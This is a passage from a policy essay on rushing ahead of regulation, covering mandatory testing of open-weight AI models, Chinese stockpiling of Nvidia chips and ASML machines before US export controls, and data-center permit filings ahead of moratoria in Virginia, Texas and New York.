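If nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after publication, governments have to test it beforehand. In his statement, Amodei therefore supports mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks, but opposes a ban on open models. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and would shield companies like Anthropic from competition. He would rather keep powerful chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation.

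On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations warned the government against broad restrictions. Their letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many military systems. Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control, but he disputes their view that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defense would take years.

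Published model weights are usefully compared to open-source software, but they are harder to repair. Programmers can fix a flaw in an open-source program by publishing a correction that its users want to install. A developer can also publish a safer version of a model, but an attacker will keep the old one.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also argues against rules that penalize openness, saying that open systems are not inherently less secure and that such rules would hand leadership in open models to other countries. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that the industry campaign went too far. It concludes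 that developers of open models should have to reduce serious risks just as developers of closed models do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach in which a rigorous risk assessment determines how open a model should be.

This position seems stronger, provided the tests are quick and apply only to very capable models. Amodei estimates that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. Regulators could use those months to study what the best closed models can do before an open model matches them. Leading Chinese founders, in Cheung and Wang's account, say the gap is closer to two years, which would give regulators much more time.

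Months of talk about a ban give anyone who fears it time to download the models. A testing rule also needs to cover more than one country, and Amodei thinks even China would have to take part. The same Lawfare article that discusses GLM-5.2 rejects the common argument that America can't risk having rules because China won't have any. China's draft controls have since made that argument harder to defend.

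An American testing rule could also be challenged under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. A developer could ask a court to suspend the rule, and if the court agreed, other developers could publish weights while the case went on.

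## Chips bought before export controls take effect

Nobody can use published weights without chips to run them on, and Amodei would rather keep powerful chips out of China than ban open models. The United States has been trying to keep such chips out since 2022. Each time it tightened the rules, Chinese companies saw the change coming and tried to buy chips before it took effect.

Buyers have good reason to rush chip purchases before export controls take effect. In Fenwick's formula, s is close to 1 because export controls rarely apply to chips already delivered, H is small because buyers would usually have wanted the chips anyway, and W is low if only weaker chips remain on sale. The seller also gains, since Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would rather sell a chip this quarter than lose the sale. By contrast, the owners of the web pages in Fenwick's example would have preferred a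 delay.

### From rumor to license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues US chip export controls. News of a draft rule often reaches the press and the industry while officials are still debating it. BIS later files the text for public inspection, and the Federal Register usually publishes it within days. The rule may take effect on the day of publication or several weeks later. Congress exempted these rules from the requirements to seek public comment and delay the effective date, as BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) notes.

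Once an export control takes effect, a seller needs a license for each covered export. BIS will refuse nearly every application under a "presumption of denial," but it can approve some under case-by-case review. Buyers can therefore stock up while the rule is only rumored, between its publication and its effective date, and sometimes under license afterward.

BIS can also notify a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a license, and the requirement applies as soon as the company receives the letter. Anthropic had no time to prepare when the department restricted its two models in June 2026. A letter leaves no time to buy chips between the announcement and the effective date, but buyers can still stock up during the months of rumor beforehand. It also binds only the company that receives it, so the government must write to every maker of a comparable chip or follow up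 with a general rule.

### Thirty days' notice, cut to one week

Nvidia responded to the first controls, in October 2022, by designing the A800 and H800, weaker versions of its A100 and H100 chips that stayed within the new limits. Chinese companies could lawfully buy them for about a year. In mid-October 2023, the U.S. Commerce Department announced a rule that covered them too, due to take effect on November 17.

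By then, Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu had ordered more than $5 billion of chips for 2024. *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia had already filled its 2023 orders and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 ones before the deadline. On October 24, however, about a week into the 30-day window, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it the rule applied to its chips immediately.

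Nvidia was rushing, but the $5 billion is a poor measure of how much. The companies may have wanted those chips for 2024 whatever the rules were, and Nvidia may never have delivered most of them. By acting early, the government cut off about three weeks of buying, but Chinese companies kept the chips they had bought during the previous year, and those stayed useful for a long time. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia in 2025 that many large models were still trained on H100s and H800s bought earlier, according to an article republished by KrASIA.

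### Memory and machines

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Chinese companies could design processors but struggled to make this memory, so they bought it abroad, much of it from Samsung. The U.S. Commerce Department published an export control on the memory on December 2, 2024, and gave sellers until December 31 to comply. Chinese buyers reportedly obtained 7 million units from Samsung before the control took effect. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses eight units, so 7 million would be enough for about 875,000 processors.

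A stock of memory can be more useful than a stock of finished chips, because Huawei can put the memory into processors it designs later. But each unit goes into only one processor, so the stock eventually runs out.

Chipmaking machines last much longer than chips and keep producing new ones for years. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. The Netherlands published controls on some of them in June 2023 and applied them from September, but licenses let ASML deliver certain models until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 49% a year later.

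Part of that increase probably came from a rush to buy, but ASML said that customers elsewhere had postponed deliveries, which let it fill old Chinese orders, many of them for machines that make less advanced chips. ASML now expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). The expected fall is consistent with an earlier rush, but the AI boom has also increased ASML's sales to other countries, so China's share could fall even if Chinese companies kept buying as much as before.

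Another buying spree began while the first still showed in the figures. In October 2026, Benchmark.pl's *Chińczycy rzucili się na sprzęt Holendrów. Chcą zrobić zapasy na 3 lata* (2026) reported that Chinese firms were buying machines in bulk before the United States could cut off access, and wanted enough to last three years. They had good reason, because a bill was pending in Congress. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) explains that the bill would bar ASML from selling or servicing machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk. Zhang reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, attributed the strong Chinese demand to new factories, which need machines whether or not the bill passes.

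The ban on servicing could matter more than the ban on sales to a company that has stockpiled machines. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. A buyer can stockpile the parts, but it still needs ASML's engineers to do the maintenance. If Congress passes the bill as described, machines bought early will be worth less, and companies will have less reason to hoard them.

### The H20 orders

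After the October 2023 rule, Nvidia designed a still weaker chip for China, the H20. KrASIA estimates that the H20 has roughly a tenth of the H100's computing power for training. In 2024, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in case the US government restricted the H20 too. They asked Nvidia for around one million H20s, about a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. In early April, the US government announced that the H20 needed an export license, and Nvidia could not deliver the full order.

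Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to a Reuters story carried by The Standard and based on reporting by The Information. KrASIA's source put the rush orders from the three companies at more than $12 billion. Both figures may be right, because the first covers all Chinese orders in the quarter and the second covers only rush orders from three companies. Both rely on anonymous sources.

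Less is known about deliveries than about orders. KrASIA's source said only that several billion dollars' worth of chips arrived before the restriction. Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge for inventory, commitments to its suppliers and related reserves. It therefore had many chips finished or on order that it could no longer send to China.

Analysts had estimated that Nvidia shipped $12 billion of H20s to China in 2024, according to *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban* (Lim, 2025). That averages $3 billion a quarter, so orders of $16 billion were more than five times the previous pace. Some of the additional $13 billion came from a real increase in demand. DeepSeek had released a cheap and very capable model in January, and Tencent began adding it to its messaging app, WeChat, in February. Reuters attributed the surge in orders to DeepSeek.

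Other evidence points to stockpiling. The companies started preparing before DeepSeek's success, and they asked for a year's supply within a few months. An executive at a leading Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia that every major company had been stockpiling the H20. The chip was legal and performed well, the executive said, so "why not?" An executive at a supplier said its Chinese clients were "very calm" after the restriction because they had known it was coming.

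The dates don't show how much of the increase was a rush, because DeepSeek's success increased the demand for chips and also made a new control more likely by alarming the US government, as an analyst told Lim. Researchers also can't look for a slump after the deadline, as they did with trucks, because the control itself stopped the sales. The H20 orders are still the best-documented rush in AI because buyers and suppliers described the motive themselves, though nobody can say whether it explains $3 billion of the orders or $10 billion.

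Later sales are only weak evidence of stockpiling. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia had shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the previous quarter. After Nvidia received licenses, it sold only about $50 million worth in the next quarter, according to TrendForce. Companies that had already stockpiled chips would buy little, but Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed the low sales on geopolitical tensions and growing competition.

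### How long a stockpile lasts

A year's supply of chips lasts less than a year if the buyer's needs are growing. Suppose a company's rate of chip purchases doubles every year, and an export control cuts it off when it has a year's worth in stock at the current rate. If it keeps expanding as planned, it will install the last of that stock after about nine months. The chips will keep working, but the company will fall behind rivals that can buy newer ones.

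Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS wrote in early 2025, in a passage Lim quotes, that it was unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two "even with extremely aggressive export controls." A stockpile that delays a control's effect by nine months would use up a large part of that lead.

The H20 stockpile was probably worth less than that. By KrASIA's comparison, all one million chips would have provided about as much training compute as 100,000 H100s, and only some of them arrived. The H20 was better suited to running finished models than to training them. Lee thought domestic chips or cloud services could partly replace it for small and midsize models, but that running out of H100s and H800s could seriously hinder the training of advanced ones. The stockpile that Chinese companies built up before October 2023, when the weakened chips were still fairly strong, may therefore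 have done the most to reduce the controls' effect.

The size of these stocks is hard to estimate from trade figures. In its fiscal year ending in January 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore, but products shipped there made up less than 2% of revenue. Many customers only handle their invoices in Singapore. A rise in sales billed to one country may therefore reflect purchases for data centers in another.

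Chinese companies also rented computing power abroad, bought Huawei's processors, and in some cases bought smuggled chips. So if a Chinese developer trains a good model two years after a control takes effect, the chips it stockpiled may have contributed a lot or very little.

### A looser rule with a quota

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government. A BIS rule implemented the policy on January 15, 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to JD Supra. An announcement like this gives buyers a reason to wait, because they will soon be able to buy a better chip.

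But the same buyers could expect the same president or a later one to change the policy. The January rule leaves them little room to stock up. An exporter may ship at most half as many units of a chip to China and Macau as it has shipped to customers in the United States. It must also show that American customers won't face delays, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.

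In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers had licenses but deliveries were negligible. The first deliveries came in August, after China had issued its own import licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

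Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Those sales were worth about a fifth of the H20 rush orders reported the year before, though the chips were far better than the H20. The American limits may have prevented a larger stockpile, but China's reluctance to let the chips in probably did as much to prevent it.

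### Renting in a hurry

Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, November 12, 2026) reported that they were trying to reserve more because they feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would lead Washington to restrict remote access. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity, and other companies had contacted data center operators.

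They had very little time, because BIS filed a rule on remote access four days later, and it took effect on November 19. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that his department and others had pushed for action for months while Commerce stood in the way.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires sellers to get a license before supplying advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure of a chip's speed. About 570 chips at the January rule's performance limit would reach it.

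The rule also applies to data centers that already served Chinese companies at that scale. They have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license, or they may face restrictions on future chip purchases. A Chinese company that reserved capacity on November 12 could therefore count on only about three months of it. Such a rule can cut off access to rented chips, unlike H20s in a Beijing data center, because the operators renting them out will want to buy more chips from Nvidia.

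Operators responded to the rule within days. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers were offering thousands of B300s, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips, meant for data centers serving Chinese companies. The president of the marketplace GPU Mart said that one seller gave the rule as its reason for selling. Operators in Asia were also looking for American tenants, and rental prices dipped. But some chips may still end up in China. Stan also describes B300 servers on sale in Shenzhen's gray market, where one vendor claimed to have Russian and Iranian customers too.

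### Does less notice mean a smaller stockpile?

| Control | Formal notice | Earlier signs | What buyers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch machine controls, September 2023 | About two months, longer for some licensed models | Months of talks with Washington | Raised China's share of ASML's machine sales to 49% |
| A800 and H800, October 2023 | 30 days, cut to about a week | A year of legal sales under an obvious gap | Had over $5 billion on order for 2024 |
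| Memory, December 2024 | About four weeks | Months of reports | Reportedly obtained 7 million Samsung units |
| H20, April 2025 | None | Preparations since 2024 | Ordered $12 billion to $16 billion, received several billion |
| Remote access, November 2026 | Three days | Months of dispute in Washington | Sought reservations that the rule could soon end |

The H20 buyers placed the largest orders in the table despite having no formal notice, because they had expected an export control since the year before. Short notice did limit how many chips arrived. Assuming that $4 billion of the $12 billion in rush orders had reached China by April 9, and that Nvidia would have delivered the rest evenly by the end of May, another 30 days would have let in about $4.6 billion more.

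Five cases involving different products and units of measurement can't establish a general rule. Supply also mattered, because Samsung and Nvidia could ship only what they had made, so a long warning helped buyers most when the factories had time to make more. Still, the pattern fits buyers' incentive to stock up once they expect controls and keep buying until the controls take effect.

The November 2026 rule suggests that regulators can also limit stockpiling by making early purchases less valuable. This works for rented chips and perhaps for machines that need servicing, but not for chips already in China, where it matters more that controls come without warning.

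### The case for giving notice

Export controls are harder to impose without warning when several countries make the product. If a US rule binds only American toolmakers, their customers may switch to ASML or Japanese suppliers. To prevent this, the US government has to persuade other governments to adopt similar controls, which takes months and involves enough people that buyers will probably hear of it. A well-coordinated control may still be more effective than a sudden one that foreign suppliers can undercut, even if buyers stockpile before it takes effect.

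Advance notice also gives people time to find mistakes in a rule. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave companies months to comply with most of it. Industry and allied governments protested, BIS abandoned the rule that May, and the November 2026 rule removed most of it from the regulations. If the whole rule had applied from the first day, exporters would have reorganized their sales around licensing requirements that lasted four months.

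The remote access rule is already in force, and BIS is collecting comments on it for 60 days. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS will add up the computing power of linked data centers. If either is badly drafted, operators will have to comply with it until BIS corrects it.

Sellers can also reasonably complain that rule changes are unfair. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the export rules in force, then took a $5.5 billion charge when the rules changed. But Nvidia knew that the US government had already restricted its two previous chips for China, and a company of its size can absorb the loss. A small distributor with one shipment of servers at sea is in a much worse position.

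The remote access rule offers that distributor some help. It includes a 30-day exemption for qualifying shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect. The exemption doesn't cover new orders, so buyers can't use the 30 days to stock up.

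## Data-center permits filed before moratoria and stricter standards

To build a data center in the United States, a developer usually needs local zoning approval, an air permit for backup generators and a utility's agreement to supply electricity. Different authorities grant these approvals, and any of them can tighten its rules while the developer is waiting for the others.

Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, report 173 new moratoria on data centers in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, writes that most local moratoria are pauses that give officials time to write development standards. Developers who learn early that a pause has been proposed can therefore expect stricter rules, and they have reason to file for permits before the pause begins.

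### Which step locks in the old rules

A developer trying to act before a rule changes has to know which step secures the right to build under the old one. Courts in most states recognize a vested right once a developer holds a valid permit and has spent substantial money relying on it. Some states protect developers earlier; in Washington, a complete building permit application fixes the zoning rules that apply to a project.

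The law firm WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes a lawsuit by the developer ECO TIP West to overturn a moratorium in Chatham County, North Carolina. The company says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center after the county issued a zoning permit confirming that the site allowed one. If the court finds that this created a vested right, the moratorium can't stop the project. A developer that had bought neighboring land but never applied for a permit would have a much weaker claim.

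A new rule can also set its own test for which projects it covers. Whether Virginia's new generator standards apply depends on the date a developer submits its application. Texas, by contrast, stopped issuing permits even to developers that had applied months earlier. An agreement with a utility secures electricity, but it doesn't exempt a developer from zoning or air pollution rules.

States also differ on whether a city or county may impose a moratorium. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of the law in all fifty states, explains that in some states local governments have only the powers the state gives them. In Virginia, one of these states, the Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that Fairfax County could not freeze development applications because no statute allowed it. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it could not lawfully impose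 a blanket moratorium, so it instead ended the automatic right to build data centers in certain zones and required developers to apply for special approval. This change took longer than a moratorium would have, which gave developers more time to act under the old rules. Pennsylvania also bars local moratoria.

Many local governments that can impose moratoria write them badly. Of the 348 moratorium texts on data centers and energy projects that Bommarito analyzed, 77% contain no exemptions. Even under these texts, a developer with a vested right doesn't need an exemption, and a county that ignores the right may have to compensate the developer. Bommarito advises officials to exempt both projects with approved permits and applications that were substantially complete before the moratorium.

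WilmerHale advises developers to obtain key permits where possible and to document what they spend in reliance on them. This is ordinary legal advice, but a developer that follows it will file earlier whenever a moratorium looks likely.

### Virginia's July 1 deadline

Data centers keep diesel generators for power failures. In April 2026 Virginia's governor signed a law requiring cleaner ones. Under the Code of Virginia, if a developer applies on or after July 1, 2026, the state may issue an air permit only if each generator's emission limit matches what a "Tier 4 equivalent" generator achieves. In practice this means adding a catalyst system for nitrogen oxides, another catalyst for carbon monoxide and a filter for soot.

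Developers had more than four months' warning of the July 1 filing date. The House of Delegates passed a version of the bill containing it on February 17, according to VPAP's *HB507* (2026), a record of the bill's progress. Virginia DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, had also proposed its own stricter generator standards from July 1, a date it says it chose to give the industry sufficient notice.

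That reason is weaker than it sounds. According to Trinity Consultants, an environmental consulting firm, the regulator found that the equipment was widely available and that data center companies were already using it and paying the higher cost. A company that had ordered older generators might still have needed a few months to change its plans, but the state could have protected it by asking for proof of the order instead of giving every applicant the same time.

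Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers raced to beat Virginia’s new clean air law*, based on public records, found that developers submitted 19 applications for generators that spring in time to use the old standards. Nearly two thirds arrived in the last two weeks of June. The generators would have a combined capacity of 2.8 gigawatts. Seven applications were for new campuses and twelve for expansions, including one for 187 generators at a Vantage data center in Loudoun County.

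The requested permits would allow the generators to emit up to 671 tons of nitrogen oxides, 374 tons of carbon monoxide and about 40 tons of soot. Oil & Gas Watch estimates that the new standards could have cut the nitrogen oxides by more than half and the carbon monoxide by 90%, or roughly 340 tons of each. These figures are based on the maximum emissions allowed, but a 2024 state report suggested that backup generators typically run at a small portion of their capacity. The actual difference will probably be much smaller unless a strained grid forces data centers to run the generators more often.

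Oil & Gas Watch does not report how many applications Virginia receives in an ordinary spring, so the dates allow only a rough check on the size of the rush. If developers had spread the 19 applications evenly between the signing on April 8 and the end of June, about three would have arrived in the last two weeks, but about twelve did. Some of the extra nine may have come from developers who would otherwise have filed in May but used all the time they had. To separate them from developers who would have waited until July or later, a researcher would need the filings for the same months of 2025 and for the second half of 2026, which would show whether applications fell afterward.

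Individual filings provide better evidence. On June 30, the last day to file under the old standards, Google applied for an air permit for Project Skye, a campus in Chesterfield County that could eventually have four buildings. The application covered one building and 21 generators, so the generators for the other three buildings will have to meet the new standards. Google may always have meant to build in phases, but that doesn't explain the filing date.

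The other large filings are harder to interpret. AVAIO Digital applied for 280 generators at Project Hercules in Appomattox County on April 9, the day after the governor signed the law. An application that size takes more than a day to prepare, so AVAIO may have started when the bill began moving through the legislature, or it may have been about to file anyway. Google applied for 129 generators at Project Raspberry, near Roanoke, on May 13, early enough that the deadline may not have influenced the filing.

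In Fenwick's terms, filing early cost these companies little and preserved a small saving on each generator, so they had an incentive to rush even though the new rule threatened none of their projects. Under the law, they only had to file paperwork to keep the whole saving. The difference in pollution could last as long as the generators do, unless the state later makes owners refit them.

Virginia's developers may soon face another deadline. *Spanberger presents slate of data center regulation proposals* (Heckt, 2026) reports that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed an executive order on September 18 to begin a wider package of data center rules.

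### Texas stops, leaks and restarts

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers' requests to connect to the power grid, and the state paused approvals. BigGo Finance's *Texas Races to Unfreeze 1,800 Data Center Projects as Developers Rush Permits* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts the affected requests at 474 gigawatts. It also says the state paused environmental permits in August. But Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, say that the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues those permits, did not freeze them until September 21.

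The pause was incomplete whichever date is right. On August 19 the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) told state legislators that there was no "moratorium" on data centers in Texas and that the governor had changed nothing of substance. Public Citizen and another group, FracTracker, found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*). In October the state suspended 17 construction permits and closed an online portal that was still approving new ones automatically.

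Texas had designed its permits to be issued quickly, which made them hard to stop. ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, explains that a site with more than 150 megawatts of emergency diesel engines could qualify under a standing rule without individual public notice or a chance of a hearing. Some power plants can get a standard permit within weeks. A governor who wants to halt permitting has to find and close each of these routes, and developers can keep using the ones still open in the meantime.

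Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa. She had promised a moratorium on data centers until the legislature passed a law giving communities a say, protecting household electricity bills and ending the centers' tax incentives. She takes office on January 19, 2027. The Texas Tribune reports that regulators are resuming environmental permits, and BigGo Finance reports that developers are hurrying to file before that date.

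Developers have a strong motive to hurry, but the report gives no count of new filings. A surge would be hard to interpret anyway, because a pause of several months creates a backlog, and many developers would have filed in late November no matter who had won.

Filing an application may not be enough to protect developers. If Hinojosa stops the state from issuing permits, an application submitted on January 18 will remain pending. Developers need the permits themselves, so the rush will mainly help those who can use the fast permitting routes. Grid connections will probably take longer. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, isn't due to publish its audit until December, and BigGo Finance does not expect it to process new requests quickly.

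A new pause might not last long. The legislature meets from January 12 to May 31, and a pause from Hinojosa's first day to the end of the session would last a little over four months, or about seven if it continued until new laws took effect in late summer. A developer that doesn't need its next permit before the fall has little to gain by filing now, unless it expects the new laws to exempt projects already under way.

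### Speculative claims on the grid

Requests for electricity in Texas total 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers. That is more than five times the highest demand the state's grid has ever recorded, 91.3 gigawatts in July 2026. One gigawatt can supply roughly a million American homes, so nobody could build more than a fraction of the requested capacity in the next few years.

Many developers don't intend to build every data center for which they request power. A company can ask for power at several sites, see which utility answers first and drop the rest. It can also claim a place in the queue now and decide later whether to build. The industry calls the result "ghost demand." State audits found that even large customers with approved capacity used less than half of it at peak.

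A request of this kind works like an option. It requires a deposit and some paperwork, and it becomes valuable if power turns scarce or the rules tighten. A developer can abandon it far more cheaply than a half-built data center. Uncertainty that might lead a firm to delay construction can therefore lead it to file more requests.

The Texas queue held 48 gigawatts in 2023, so it grew almost tenfold in three years. Most of that growth probably came from developers competing for limited power during a boom, rather than rushing to beat a rule. Each new claim lengthened the wait and gave the next company more reason to claim early. The prospect of a moratorium adds to this incentive, but the number of requests doesn't show by how much.

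Charging more for a place in the queue seems to help. After the utility Exelon raised its deposit requirements, its pipeline of projects considered highly likely shrank by 40%, according to BigGo Finance's account of a Reuters analysis. A higher deposit raises H, the cost of hurrying, for everyone, but matters most to companies that hold many claims and expect to use few. It also favors rich developers over poorer ones with serious plans.

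These claims also affect the rules. Officials who see 474 gigawatts of requests may plan for far more power plants than Texas needs. They may also impose a halt that a realistic figure would not have justified, and residents who hear the same 474-gigawatt figure have reason to demand one.

### Why the moratoria delay so few projects

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction, examined the effects of local moratoria project by project. In October 2026, it found about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity in areas with a moratorium and expected delays to only 2.3 gigawatts, or 11%. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the delayed capacity comes from three projects. In September, SemiAnalysis had estimated delays to 1.5 of roughly 20 gigawatts. Both estimates exclude Texas's state permit freeze.

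According to the October audit, moratoria tend not to cover a project's site, the permit it needs or the date it needs it. A county's moratorium may not apply to land inside a city. It may stop rezoning when a project already has its zoning and needs only a building permit. It may also expire before the developer needs the approval it blocks. For example, a six-month pause on new applications doesn't affect a project whose next application is due in a year.

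Most of the data centers due in 2027 are also too far into construction for a pause to affect them. Barkin and colleagues estimate that developers have broken ground on about three quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due that year across the 20 leading states. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts at an advanced stage on 40 campuses, most of them more than half finished.

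Some of these projects are safe because their developers hurried, and others because they were early for ordinary reasons, but the audit can't show which are which. A count of delayed projects also misses those that developers never proposed, or moved to the next county before a local halt took effect. This undercount may be growing. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) finds that governments increasingly act before anyone has proposed a specific project, and a halt imposed that early can keep developers away without delaying any listed project.

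Data Center Watch, which tracks local resistance, put the value of blocked or delayed projects at $64 billion as of early 2025, as Bommarito notes. That figure makes the opposition look far more effective, but moratoria can explain little of it. Only 24 of the 213 dated moratoria in Bommarito's inventory, which also covers solar, wind and battery projects, came before 2025. Local governments can block a project without a moratorium, for instance by refusing to rezone the land.

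The number of moratoria is also a poor guide to their effect, partly because people count different things. Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites a Heatmap tally from August of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centers, including restrictions short of a halt. Two weeks earlier, Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) had put the number of localities with an approved pause at 100 or more.

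Data-center delays often have causes other than new rules. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, traced that claim to a Bloomberg article about shortages of electrical parts. According to a report quoted in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), power remained a constraint, and developers who had secured power and equipment early were bringing capacity online fast. Companies would have good reason to secure both early even if no government were considering a pause.

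The 2028 projects are much more exposed. Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts that year, most of it not yet under construction and nearly 30% of it in Texas. They call a prolonged permit freeze there the biggest risk to their forecast. Oregon has also stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits for data centers until July 2027. These state freezes cover a much larger area than a county moratorium, and they block permits that a project may still need after it has obtained its zoning.

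SemiAnalysis has customers who want to know whether data centers will open on time, and it has argued publicly that people exaggerate the effect of moratoria. These are reasons to want a second audit. But its method of following each project to the permit it needs next suits the question better than adding up local laws or announced investments.

### New York's pause and the lawsuits

New York imposed the first statewide moratorium. On June 4, 2026, its legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for data centers expected to draw more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill, and on July 14 she issued a narrower executive order that pauses discretionary environmental permits for a year for data centers above 50 megawatts. During that year the state will study how data centers affect electricity, water and air, and draw up a framework for what developers should offer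 host communities.

Developers had almost six weeks to seek permits between the vote and the order. Neither WilmerHale nor Brookings mentions a surge in applications. The higher threshold gave some developers an easier option than rushing to file, since a company planning 60 megawatts could avoid the pause by proposing 49.

Maine was nearly the first to impose a moratorium. Its legislature voted to bar data-center permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one project with strong local support. Leaving out exemptions keeps developers from benefiting by moving early, but in Maine it meant that no moratorium took effect. A federal moratorium is much less likely. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for one in March, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says it is widely seen as unlikely to advance, so it gives developers little reason to hurry.

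Several developers have challenged local moratoria in court. Hill County became the first Texas county to adopt one, and the developer RCM Hill sued it for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally have no zoning power. The commissioners repealed the moratorium two weeks after adopting it and replaced it with a checklist for developers. RCM Hill dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees. A rural county can't easily risk a nine-figure judgment, so a developer may not need to win such a case to end a moratorium.

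A developer planning California's biggest data center is challenging Imperial County's emergency moratorium in court. State law allows such a moratorium only if there is a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and the developer says local opposition isn't one. At a hearing in July, the court pressed the county to say what irreparable harm justified the moratorium.

American courts usually defer to local governments on land use, but they expect written findings that explain why a halt is necessary. Bommarito found that fewer than one in four moratoria included detailed findings. Officials who act quickly to stop a filing rush have less time to write them, but if they spend two months on the findings, developers can use that time to file.

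### Whether to halt at all

Supporters of moratoria point out that a local government can't write good standards while applications pile up under the old ones. Virginia, for example, announced a stricter rule and kept accepting applications under the old one. A pause also improves a government's bargaining position. WilmerHale suggests that New York's order could set a baseline for local negotiations before developers have secured their permits, when they still have reason to make concessions.

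In *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, Depp (2026) argues against the moratoria with Adam Smith's "man of system," a planner who thinks he can move people around like chess pieces. Developers do respond in ways officials may not want. BigGo Finance reports that some in Texas are planning their own gas-fired power plants to avoid waiting for the grid. A town that keeps a data center out may also push it to a place with dirtier power or less water.

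Brookings accepts that a pause can give a community time but doubts it will slow projects already under way or reduce demand for computing. It wants governments to use the time to collect data, require companies to disclose their effects, and protect households from higher electricity bills. Public Citizen wants Texas to go further by ending its sales tax exemption for data centers and giving counties more power to regulate them.

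The objection that moratoria stop few projects is fair mainly for data centers due in 2027. Governments can still reach many of those due in 2028 before construction starts. Whether a moratorium is worthwhile depends on what officials do during it. Bommarito advises them to start work at once and begin drafting permanent standards by the midpoint, because courts will ask what they accomplished. If they have written nothing when the moratorium ends, developers can file under the same rules as before, with several more months of preparation.

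## Interim moratoria: when a temporary halt stops a rush

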